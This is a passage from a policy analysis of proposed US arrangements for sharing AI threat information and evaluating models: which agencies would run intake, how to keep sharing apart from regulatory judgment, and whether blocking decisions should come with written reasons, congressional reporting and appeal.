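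Information would again flow from companies to the government. Michael is also an awkward choice, because he is a Pentagon official designing the channel for AI incidents, and the 2015 sharing law keeps the Defense Department from running an intake channel for threat indicators. It is not publicly clear which agency will operate the new channel. If the Pentagon does, a company that reports an indicator there would probably lose its immunity under that law, and Anthropic would be reporting its failures to a department that is trying to remove its products.

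*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports Kupor's defense of the light approach: fixed rules could become obsolete at once and might have unintended effects. He and others in the administration think that outside audits and direct reports to company boards carry serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of ordinary government oversight.

Curi also describes a divided administration. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have encouraged some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary model reviews. David Sacks and Michael are wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. Kupor suggested that the group might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies. That would be nearly the opposite of a single hub for judging models, though agencies could still share threat knowledge in one place.

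CISA has no seat on the task force, and experts told Geller that this could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators. The agency's absence may partly reflect how weak it had become. In May, before the task force existed, Michael Daniel told Axios that CISA would normally explain to policymakers how threats were changing and how industry was responding, but that it lacked "the bench strength" to do so. The Brennan Center noted in its analysis of the June order that CISA had also had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office.

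CISA's absence from the task force also matters for testing. CISA helps set up NSA's classified benchmark and knows many of the companies that attackers target, so it could have told the task force which parts of the benchmark civilian testers most needed to understand. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also has none of the four seats.

The task force does have one advantage that none of the think tanks could have counted on, which is that its chairman, Clayton, settles disputes over tear lines. If CAISI asked for a sentence on how long foreign teams spend searching a network and NSA refused, an intelligence office could take the request through the existing appeal process, and Clayton could decide it in the testers' favor. This would need no new building, law or budget. There is no public sign that anyone has tried it.

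### Sharing without judging

A developer that asks for help with a weak test is admitting that it may have underestimated its model. If the office that helps also decides whether the model is dangerous, a developer that asks honestly gives the office evidence against itself, so a cautious developer asks fewer questions. The office might also let that decision influence what it shares.

Hersman would address this with firewalls. Officials could not use shared threat data to punish a company through regulation or law enforcement. Companies would share suspicious prompts and findings about what their models can do, but not logs that identify users. The 2015 law protects indicators in a similar way.

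The plan has two gaps. First, the center would evaluate models itself, but the plan doesn't specify whether a bad result counts as shared data. Second, the firewall covers "punitive" action, and the Commerce Department would surely have described the June directive as protective. If Amazon's report had reached officials through the center, those officials could have argued that the firewall did not apply.

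Rosen and Covino's proposal would separate intelligence from testing, but CAISI would both receive companies' admissions and evaluate their models. CAISI cannot block a release, though its parent department has shown that it can use export controls to nearly the same effect. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would use outside assessors to separate testing from NSA, but government agencies would still make the final decision.

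Complete separation would have a cost of its own. Judges who never saw current intelligence would rely on old assumptions about attackers, and there are probably too few cleared specialists to staff two independent teams. It seems more realistic to let the same experts share knowledge and advise on tests, and to give the decision to someone else, who has to explain it. The plans are much vaguer about that part:

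| Safeguard | Fusion center | ODNI with CAISI | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian chair | Undecided; agencies and companies would share governance | CAISI is civilian, ODNI is an intelligence body | No, the intelligence director chairs it |
| Written reasons for a decision | Not included | Not included | None announced |
| Reports to Congress | Oversight rules modelled on the counterterrorism center's | Not included, though Congress would authorize CAISI | None announced; it reports to the president and Wiles |
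| Appeal | Not included | Not included | None announced |

In June, written reasons would have helped most. A letter naming the technique and the ability that officials feared would have let Anthropic run its comparison that night. The government could have put any secret reasoning in a classified annex for the company's cleared staff. Reports to Congress would work more slowly but would show whether the department applied the same standard to every developer.

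An appeal would need a reviewer who had not made the original decision and could see all the evidence, perhaps with help from the reserve. Courts can do this, but Anthropic's case over the Pentagon's supply chain label has lasted most of a year, and a model may be out of date after that long. Anthropic has said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent and fair process, so at least one developer might accept both the blocking power and the review.

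If attackers were already using a jailbreak, officials could act before a hearing, but their order would lapse unless they gave their reasons within two days. This would address the usual objection that a hearing takes too long. A civilian chair would have made the least difference, because a civilian department suspended the models.
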